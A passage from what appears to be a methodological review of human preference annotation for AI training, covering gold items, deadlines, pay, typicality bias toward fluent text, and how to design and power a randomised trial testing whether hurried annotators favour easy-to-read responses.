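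Two gold items are also too few to decide who deserves a bonus, since someone flipping a coin gets both right a quarter of the time. Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend a few dozen to a hundred. Instructions can also require people to give a wrong answer. In one pair, the instruction was to select a response that explained how to hurt a former partner on social media. Someone who compared the responses carefully but overlooked the instruction would have failed the test.

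The ordinary-looking items test judgment, but not very deeply. In the pair about the former partner, one response begins by condemning the idea and the other by explaining how to carry it out, so annotators can choose correctly after reading only the first sentences. Gold items like this can identify people who click at random but not people who skim, and they don't reward checking facts.

The usual ways of choosing gold items favour such easy cases. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) used gold items on which most people in a pilot study had agreed (13 or 14 out of 15 in one set). This protects workers from losing pay over a matter of opinion, but it tends to exclude subtle errors, because many people in the pilot study will have missed them.

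Selecting gold items with a reward model has a similar problem. If the model has learned a typicality bias, its confidence will be highest for some pairs simply because one response is more typical. Annotators would then be paid for sharing the bias. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that experts filter the model's selection, which would help if the experts check the facts instead of relying on first impressions.

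The correct choice on a gold item can be certain without being obvious. For instance, a polished answer might give the wrong year for a treaty and a clumsy answer the right year. Annotators who look up the year will choose correctly, but those who go by how well the answers read will choose the wrong one. A bonus for correct choices on such items would reward checking, provided that annotators have the time and the means to look things up.

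### Experiments on time and pay in crowd work

Time limits can improve crowd judgments. In *Crowdsourcing Relevance Assessments*, Maddalena, Basaldella and colleagues (2016) had crowd workers judge whether documents were relevant to a topic, either with one of several kinds of time limit or with none. Workers agreed more with professional assessors when they had a limit, and the best results came with 25 to 30 seconds per document. Perhaps the limits kept workers from turning to other things. The result may not apply to comparisons of AI responses, since people can often recognise a document's topic at a glance but can't verify a calculation that way.

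*Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022) concerns a task closer to checking an answer. Crowd workers answered questions about a text, in some conditions with extracts and written arguments for different answers. They had 60 seconds to read before the material disappeared, then 30 seconds to choose an answer. After several workers complained that they couldn't read the arguments in time, the researchers raised the reading limit to 90 seconds for half of the questions, but accuracy rose only slightly. The researchers later tried 120 seconds too. Longer limits helped most when workers had only the text, perhaps because the extracts and arguments had already directed the others to the relevant parts.

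Even 120 seconds may have been too short to read such material properly, so the small gains don't rule out a benefit from unlimited time. In *Time-Sensitive Bayesian Information Aggregation for Crowdsourcing Systems* (2015), workers who spent longer did better on some items and worse on others, so a single minimum or maximum time wouldn't suit every item.

For *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger experiment on pay, with 2,784 participants. Each participant saw ten tables from company reports, each with a greenhouse gas emissions figure that supposedly came from an AI system, and checked whether the figure was correct. Half of the participants could earn a 75 pence bonus if their accuracy was in the top 10 percent.

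The bonus had no meaningful effect on accuracy, but it was a weak incentive. An average participant could expect only 7.5 pence from it (10 percent of 75 pence), on top of a base payment of 1.95 pounds. Beck and colleagues also suggest that people were already doing their best and that the task was too hard for many of them.

The kinds of errors people caught support this explanation. Participants corrected 82 percent of spelling errors, such as a figure with two digits swapped, and about 77 percent of figures that came from the wrong year or category. They corrected only 31 percent of errors that required understanding the rules for counting emissions, even though the rules appeared on every screen. Each percentage rests on only a few tables, but the differences are large. They suggest that people who review AI output can more easily find errors they can see by comparing numbers than errors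 they have to reason about. A bonus for overall accuracy may therefore make people check more carefully for the visible errors but do little to help them correct the others.

Beck and colleagues also varied how much work it took to report an error. Half the participants had to enter the correct figure whenever they rejected one, while the others only had to reject it. Those who had to enter a figure let more wrong figures pass but also rejected fewer correct ones, so their overall accuracy did not suffer. Annotators could likewise report fewer strong preferences if these require a written justification and "about the same" does not. Asking for a reason after every choice avoids this and, as the studies of rationales found, need not take much longer.

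The total time participants spent was almost uncorrelated with their accuracy. After Beck and colleagues adjusted for differences such as age and attitudes to AI, slower participants were somewhat more accurate, but they also rejected more correct figures. Participants averaged 71 seconds on each of the first three tables and 48 on each of the rest, perhaps because they had learned the task or were losing patience.

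Other evidence on pay is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite a 2015 study in which performance-based pay made crowd workers more engaged, and studies from 2011 and 2013 in which it had no effect. Higher fixed payments have not consistently improved the quality of labels either. Beck and colleagues also cite a 2022 study by Rastogi and colleagues in which people with less time stayed closer to an AI system's suggestion. This resembles the predicted effect that people in a hurry rely more on processing ease, but people may follow a suggestion because they trust its source rather than because it is easy to read.

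The idea that short limits and low piece rates make preference data favour smooth text is an inference, because none of these experiments randomly assigned deadlines or pay to people comparing AI responses and then measured how much ease influenced their choices. The inference rests on annotators' reports of skimming and on the headline experiments, in which people judged less accurately when they had too little time to take in the text. It also assumes that people who know less about the content will rely on ease instead.

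Annotators short of time might use a shortcut other than processing ease. Some may choose at random, which adds noise but favours neither smooth nor awkward text. Others may prefer the longer response because it looks thorough, or the first one because they read it more closely than the second. Showing the two responses in random order would balance out a preference for the first, but a preference for smooth text would remain.

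## Testing an annotation scheme for reliance on ease: a worked example

An organiser can test whether a deadline makes annotators favour smooth text by imposing it on a random half of them and comparing the two halves' choices. The test requires a model of how ease and quality together produce a choice, and research on typicality bias offers a starting point.

### The typicality-bias model

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, wanted to explain why chatbots give so little variety, for example by telling the same joke about coffee five times in a row. They trace this to the preference data used in training. In their model, the reward that annotators' choices assign to a response is

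reward = true quality + α × log-probability of the text + noise.

The log-probability comes from a base model, which is trained to predict text but not yet trained on human preferences. It is high when the base model gives each word a high probability. If α is above zero, annotators prefer the more typical of two equally good responses.

To estimate α, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and for overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that had the same prompt and equal correctness ratings. For each response, they calculated the average log-probability per token (a word or piece of a word) under two base models, Llama 3.1 405B and GLM 4.5. They then fitted a logistic regression that used the difference in log-probability to predict which response had the higher helpfulness rating. The estimate of α was 0.57 with Llama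 and 0.65 with GLM, each with a standard error of 0.07.

An α of 0.57 means that a response whose tokens are on average 2.7 times as probable as the other response's (one unit on the natural logarithmic scale) has a 64 percent chance of getting the higher rating. Most pairs differ by less than this, and with a difference of one standard deviation, the chance is 59 or 60 percent, depending on the base model. When Zhang and colleagues used all 28,283 pairs and adjusted for correctness instead of matching on it, α was 0.46 and 0.49 for the two base models.

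These estimates may partly reflect real differences in quality. Two responses can be equally correct although one is better organised or more complete, and the better one may also be more typical. The reported regressions also have no term for length. The people who rated correctness in HelpSteer could have found smooth responses more convincing, so responses matched on these ratings may still differ in true correctness.

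Zhang and colleagues also sampled 2,500 preference pairs from each of four other datasets. The preferred response was the more probable one in 52 to 62 percent of pairs, depending on the dataset and the base model. This comparison doesn't control for response quality, and in one of the datasets GPT-4 made the choices instead of people.

Developers usually train a model to earn a high reward while penalising it for departing from the base model. The weaker this penalty, the more a positive α reduces variety. If β is the strength of the penalty, the trained model's probabilities for equally good responses are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ = 1 + α/β. Suppose a base model tells one of two equally good jokes 60 percent of the time and the other 40 percent. With α = 0.57 and β = 0.1, γ is 6.7, and the trained model tells the first joke 94 percent of the time.

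But in the paper's first version, this formula uses the log-probability of the whole text, while the estimate of 0.57 is for the average log-probability per token. If each joke is 20 tokens long, the corresponding weight for the whole text is 0.57/20, or about 0.03. Then γ is only 1.3, and the first joke's share rises from 60 to 63 percent. The HelpSteer result is therefore better evidence that raters favour typical text than that this preference explains the repeated jokes.

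### Why log-probability is only a proxy for ease

Log-probability depends on the text and the base model, whereas felt ease also depends on the reader and the page. A claim feels easier to someone who read it yesterday, and a cardiologist reads a paragraph about heart valves more easily than a lawyer does, but the log-probability doesn't change with the reader. Small print makes text harder to read without changing its log-probability. Legal boilerplate can be highly predictable and still tiring to read.

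Spelling mistakes and nonsense also lower log-probability, and annotators should care about both. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026), which also measures typicality by predictability, cites evidence that the quality of generated text falls when the text is very predictable or very unpredictable. It concludes that a test of whether judges have a taste for novelty must hold the value of the texts fixed. A test for reliance on ease must also hold value fixed.

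In a trial, the organiser can measure ease more directly by asking separate readers with no deadline how easy each response is to read. Log-probability is still a useful check because it takes little computation. If the two measures give different results, typicality and readability are probably having different effects.

### Adding a deadline to the model

For a choice between responses A and B, the model becomes

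P(choose A) = logistic(b × quality difference + a × ease difference),

where logistic(x) = 1 / (1 + e^−x) and both differences are A minus B. The weights a and b can differ between annotators with and without a deadline. This allows for both ways in which ease can gain influence, since a may rise or b may fall.

The following example uses invented weights of a = 0.3 and b = 1 without a deadline. If one unit of ease is one standard deviation of the differences between pairs, 0.3 is slightly below the value the HelpSteer estimates imply (0.35 with Llama). The responses in the first two rows are one unit apart in ease.

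| | No deadline (a = 0.3, b = 1) | Ease gains weight (a = 0.5, b = 1) | Quality loses weight (a = 0.3, b = 0.6) | Both lose weight (a = 0.18, b = 0.6) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal quality: easier response wins | 57.4% | 62.2% | 57.4% | 54.5% |
| Easier response worse by 0.5: easier response wins | 45.0% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 47.0% |
| Equal ease, 1 unit apart in quality: better response wins | 73.1% | 73.1% | 64.6% | 64.6% |

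When the easier response is worse by 0.5, its share rises from 45 to 50 percent whether a rises to 0.5 or b falls to 0.6. An organiser who used only such pairs would know that people chose the easier response more often under the deadline, but not why. Equal-quality pairs distinguish the two changes because the quality difference is zero, so b has no effect. In those pairs, the easier response's share rises to 62.2 percent if a rises and stays at 57.4 percent if b falls.

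The last column describes annotators who become more erratic under a deadline, perhaps because some of them click at random. Both weights fall by 40 percent, so annotators follow both ease and quality less often. The ratio a/b is the quality difference that exactly cancels one unit of ease. It stays at 0.3 in this case but rises to 0.5 in the other two. The organiser should therefore report a, b and their ratio, and also needs equal-ease pairs to estimate b precisely.

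### Making pairs of equal quality

Existing preference data often lack near-ties, which matter most here because a small difference in ease can decide them. HelpSteer2-Preference, a successor to HelpSteer, leaves out pairs that annotators called indistinguishable, according to *A Systematic Analysis of Base Model Choice for Reward Modeling* (2025). *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* tests its models only on choices that annotators called "much better", because these were more consistent. Both ways of removing near-ties are reasonable for training or testing a model.

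The organiser can instead write two versions of the same response that make the same claims, one in plain sentences and the other in longer sentences with rarer words. A language model could do this cheaply, but it may change the meaning. *From 'May' to 'Is'* (2026) examines how language models distort certainty when they rewrite text. Its participants read pairs of texts expressing the same scientific finding, one written by a person and one by a model, and judged which sounded more confident. Readers other than the annotators could judge the trial's pairs in the same way. If one version says that a drug "may" help and the other says that it does, annotators who prefer the second may be choosing the stronger claim rather than the easier wording.

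Quality ratings should come from people outside the trial who have ample time and can check the facts, preferably from a plain list of each response's claims. Otherwise, the ratings may include a bonus for ease. Suppose the bonus is 0.2 units of quality for each unit of ease. If raters consider two responses equal, the one that is one unit easier is really 0.2 units worse, and it wins 52.5 percent of the time instead of 57.4. If the deadline lowers the weight on quality, b, to 0.6 and leaves the weight on ease, a, unchanged, this share rises to 54.5 percent. The organiser would wrongly conclude that ease had gained weight.

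When the better output is almost always the longer one, statistical adjustment after the judgments are collected can't reliably show whether judges followed quality or length. *JudgmentBench* used model outputs generated at different levels of quality, and the better output was also longer in 99.3 percent of the original comparisons. Human judges preferred the better output in 66.9 percent of comparisons.

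The researchers therefore generated new outputs with the length difference reversed and asked returning annotators to judge again. If reversing length changes nothing else, half of the drop in the better output's win rate is due to length. For example, if the win rate falls from 67 percent to 59 percent, length contributed 4 of the original 17 points above 50 percent, and quality contributed the other 13. But as the paper notes, longer outputs may contain more useful analysis, and regenerating an output can also change its quality.

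The simplest approach in the trial is to keep the two versions about equally long. If their lengths differ, the regression can include the difference. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) uses this method with votes from the French chatbot comparison site Compar:IA, including the difference between the two responses on each presentation feature. The regression should also let the weight of length vary with the deadline, because hurried annotators may finish reading only the shorter response.

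### How many comparisons the trial needs

To detect a rise from 57.4 to 62.2 percent, the number of equal-quality comparisons in each condition is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁ × (1 − p₁) + p₂ × (1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²,

where p₁ and p₂ are the two shares. The value 1.96 belongs to a two-sided test at the 5 percent level, and 0.84 to an 80 percent chance of detecting the rise. The result is about 1,630 comparisons per condition, if all of them are independent.

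They are not independent if each annotator judges many pairs, because some people have a stronger taste for smooth text than others. The intraclass correlation measures how much more alike one annotator's choices are than choices by different annotators. A value of 0.02 sounds negligible, but it means that annotators' underlying rates of choosing the easier response have a standard deviation of about 7 points. With m comparisons per annotator, the required number grows by a factor of

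1 + (m − 1) × intraclass correlation.

If each annotator makes 50 comparisons and the correlation is 0.02, the factor is 1 + 49 × 0.02 = 1.98, and each condition needs about 3,230 comparisons, or 65 annotators. If the correlation is 0.05, each condition needs about 5,630 comparisons, or 113 annotators. Only a pilot study with similar texts and annotators can show which figure is realistic. Recruiting more annotators to make fewer comparisons each would reduce the total number of comparisons. Having each annotator work both with and without the deadline would also reduce it, though habits from one condition may then carry over to the other.

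At five minutes per comparison and 15 dollars an hour, 3,230 comparisons in each condition would cost about 8,100 dollars in total. Each annotator would work for more than four hours, so the organiser should spread the work over several sessions and randomise the order of the pairs.

If the deadline raises *a* only to 0.4, the trial needs about four times as many comparisons to detect the smaller effect. Making the responses two units apart in ease reduces the number of independent comparisons needed to detect the original effect from 1,630 to about 460. But the differences in ease may then be larger than in ordinary annotation, so the result depends more heavily on the model being right.

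Detecting a fall in b from 1 to 0.6 also takes about 460 independent comparisons per condition, using equal-ease pairs one unit apart in quality. These comparisons are in addition to those using equal-quality pairs.

If the trial finds no difference between the conditions, the 95 percent interval will extend about 3.4 points on either side of zero. That would rule out the rise of 4.8 points in the example, but not a rise of 2 or 3 points.

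### Missed deadlines and excluded annotators

Annotators with a deadline will sometimes fail to answer in time, and the comparisons they miss are unlikely to be a random sample. Suppose they are given 1,000 pairs of equally good responses, answer 800 in time, and choose the easier response in 480 of those (60 percent). In the other 200 pairs, both responses took a long time to read, and the annotators would have chosen the easier one in only 94 (47 percent). The share across all 1,000 pairs is then 57.4 percent, the same as without a deadline. Dropping the missed comparisons would make it look as though the deadline had raised the share to 60 percent.

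One remedy is to hide the texts at the deadline and then require a choice. This limits reading time rather than time for the whole task, so it suits only some annotation schemes. If the deadline has to end the task, the organiser should report what the result would be if all missing choices had gone to the easier response, and what it would be if they had all gone to the harder one. Even with 5 percent of choices missing, these two results are five points apart, slightly more than the effect in the example.

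Quality checks can also remove different kinds of people from the two groups. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* excluded 151 of 972 judgments because of incomplete pairs, failed attention checks or other abnormal behaviour. *From 'May' to 'Is'* excluded annotators under rules set in advance, including three for spending too much time off-screen. Limiting off-screen time makes sense when people only compare two texts. In a trial where they may look up facts, it could exclude those who check most carefully, who would be more common in the group without a deadline.

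Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. Because exclusions can change results this much, the main analysis should include everyone assigned to a condition. A second analysis can exclude people based on their behaviour before the deadline began.

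Comparing fast and slow annotators in ordinary work records cannot replace random assignment, because fast workers may be more experienced, better readers or less conscientious, and any of these could change how strongly they rely on ease. Self-selection can also affect a randomised trial if the organiser announces the deadline too early and slow readers in one group decline to take part. Annotators should agree to work under any of the conditions before they learn which one they have been assigned.

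### Adding pay as a second factor

The same trial can test pay if the organiser randomly assigns each annotator to one of four groups, with or without a deadline and with hourly pay or a piece rate. The weight of ease is then

a = a₀ + a₁ × deadline + a₂ × piece rate + a₃ × deadline × piece rate,

where "deadline" and "piece rate" are 1 if the condition applies and 0 if it does not. The weight of quality has its own version of this equation. The term a₃ shows whether a deadline has a different effect under a piece rate.

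It may well have a smaller one, since people on piece rates already have a reason to hurry. In this invented example, a is 0.3 for annotators with hourly pay and no deadline, and 0.5 for everyone else. These are the easier response's shares in equal-quality pairs:

| | Hourly pay | Piece rate |
|---|---|---|
| No deadline | 57.4% | 62.2% |
| Deadline | 62.2% | 62.2% |

The deadline adds 4.8 points with hourly pay and nothing with a piece rate, an average of 2.4 points. If the deadline had the same effect under both kinds of pay, the original 130 annotators, divided among four groups, would be enough to test the effects of both the deadline and pay. Because its effect differs, a test with 130 annotators would detect the deadline's average effect less than a third of the time. To detect the 4.8-point difference between the deadline's effects under the two kinds of pay, the organiser would need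 about 520 annotators, four times as many.

The amount of pay should not vary with the method of payment. If a comparison takes five minutes without a deadline and three with one, a piece rate of 1.25 dollars pays 15 dollars an hour in the first case and 25 in the second. Paying 75 cents per comparison under the deadline would make hourly earnings equal. Gold items and any bonuses attached to them should be the same in all four groups.

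### What response times can reveal

The simplest use of timing logs is to check whether the deadline affected anyone. If annotators without a limit usually take two minutes, a three-minute limit will rarely matter. The logs can also be used to identify annotators who answered too quickly to have read both responses.

Much current research has a more ambitious aim, which is to infer the strength of preferences from response times. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a diffusion model, like the one described earlier for truth judgments. If d is the difference in reward and h the threshold that the accumulated evidence must reach, then

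P(choose A) = logistic(2 × h × d)

average decision time = h × tanh(h × d) / d,

where tanh is the hyperbolic tangent. When d is zero, the average time is h². A clear preference produces a fast decision. With a threshold of 1, the average time is 1 unit when the responses seem equally good and 0.76 when d is 1.

But an annotator who sees no difference between the responses also takes 0.76 units if her threshold is 0.87. A fast answer can therefore come from either a clear preference or a low standard of evidence, and a deadline is likely to lower that standard. A lower threshold also reduces the influence of ease and quality on choices in the same proportion, as in the last column of the first table. In principle, choices and times together can separate d from h.

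Choices and decision times can't show whether d came from quality or ease. If half a unit of quality and half a unit of ease contribute equally to d, they produce the same choices and decision times. The organiser still has to know how the responses differ in ease and quality.

Differences in reading time add to the problem. The model includes a fixed period for taking in the options, but Sawarni and colleagues say this period may depend on the text when people judge language. If one pair takes 30 seconds less to read than another, annotators will answer it sooner even if they prefer neither response. An analyst who ignored reading time would mistake ease of reading for strength of preference.

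Two papers show why researchers nevertheless want this information. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) proves, within its model, that choices alone are not always enough to adapt to a new kind of annotator, and that adding response times solves the problem. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) uses response times to estimate the average preference of anonymous annotators who disagree.

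For instance, if a quarter of annotators prefer A by 4 units and the rest prefer B by 1, the average preference is 0.25 units in favour of A. With a threshold of ½, however, annotators choose A only 45 percent of the time. Those who strongly prefer A decide in about half the time the others take, which is a clue to how strong their preference is. The average would still include any part of that strength that comes from ease. Both methods also assume that annotators share a threshold, so an analyst would have to allow for a different threshold under a deadline.

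So far, the evidence comes more from simulations than from people. Sawarni and colleagues simulated both the choices and the response times, even in experiments with real images. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) used real response times from MultiPref, a dataset with judgments from 227 crowd workers. It trained reward models on rankings that treated a faster choice as a stronger preference, and compared times only within each annotator so that differences in speed between annotators would not affect the rankings.

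With simulated response times, Kaufmann and colleagues' method matched the standard one using 61 to 83 percent as much data. The real response times from MultiPref did not help. Agreement between annotators was a better sign of how strong a preference was, and using it improved the reward model's score on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Kaufmann and colleagues suggest that MultiPref's times were uninformative because annotators also had to rate the strength of each preference and justify it. An organiser should therefore record when an annotator makes each choice separately from the time spent on later questions.

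*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* leaves out unusually long and short logged times to reduce the influence of breaks. In a trial of deadlines, however, some of the longest times may come from annotators who were checking facts. The organiser can exclude these times when describing typical speed but should keep the choices those annotators made.

The regression that estimates the deadline's effect should not control for response time. The deadline works partly by shortening the time people take, so comparing only people who took equally long would remove some of the effect. Only the random assignment of the deadline supports the conclusion that hurry causes reliance on ease, because smooth text is quicker to read and quick answers could therefore go with smooth responses even if hurry had no effect.

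More detailed records could help explain the result. The system in *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) records about every 0.1 seconds which part of a response a user is looking at and where the mouse is. The organiser could use such data to see whether hurried annotators who chose a smooth but wrong answer reached the sentence with the error. If they didn't, a longer time limit might help. If they read it, they may not have recognised the error, or may have minded it less than the other response's awkward prose.
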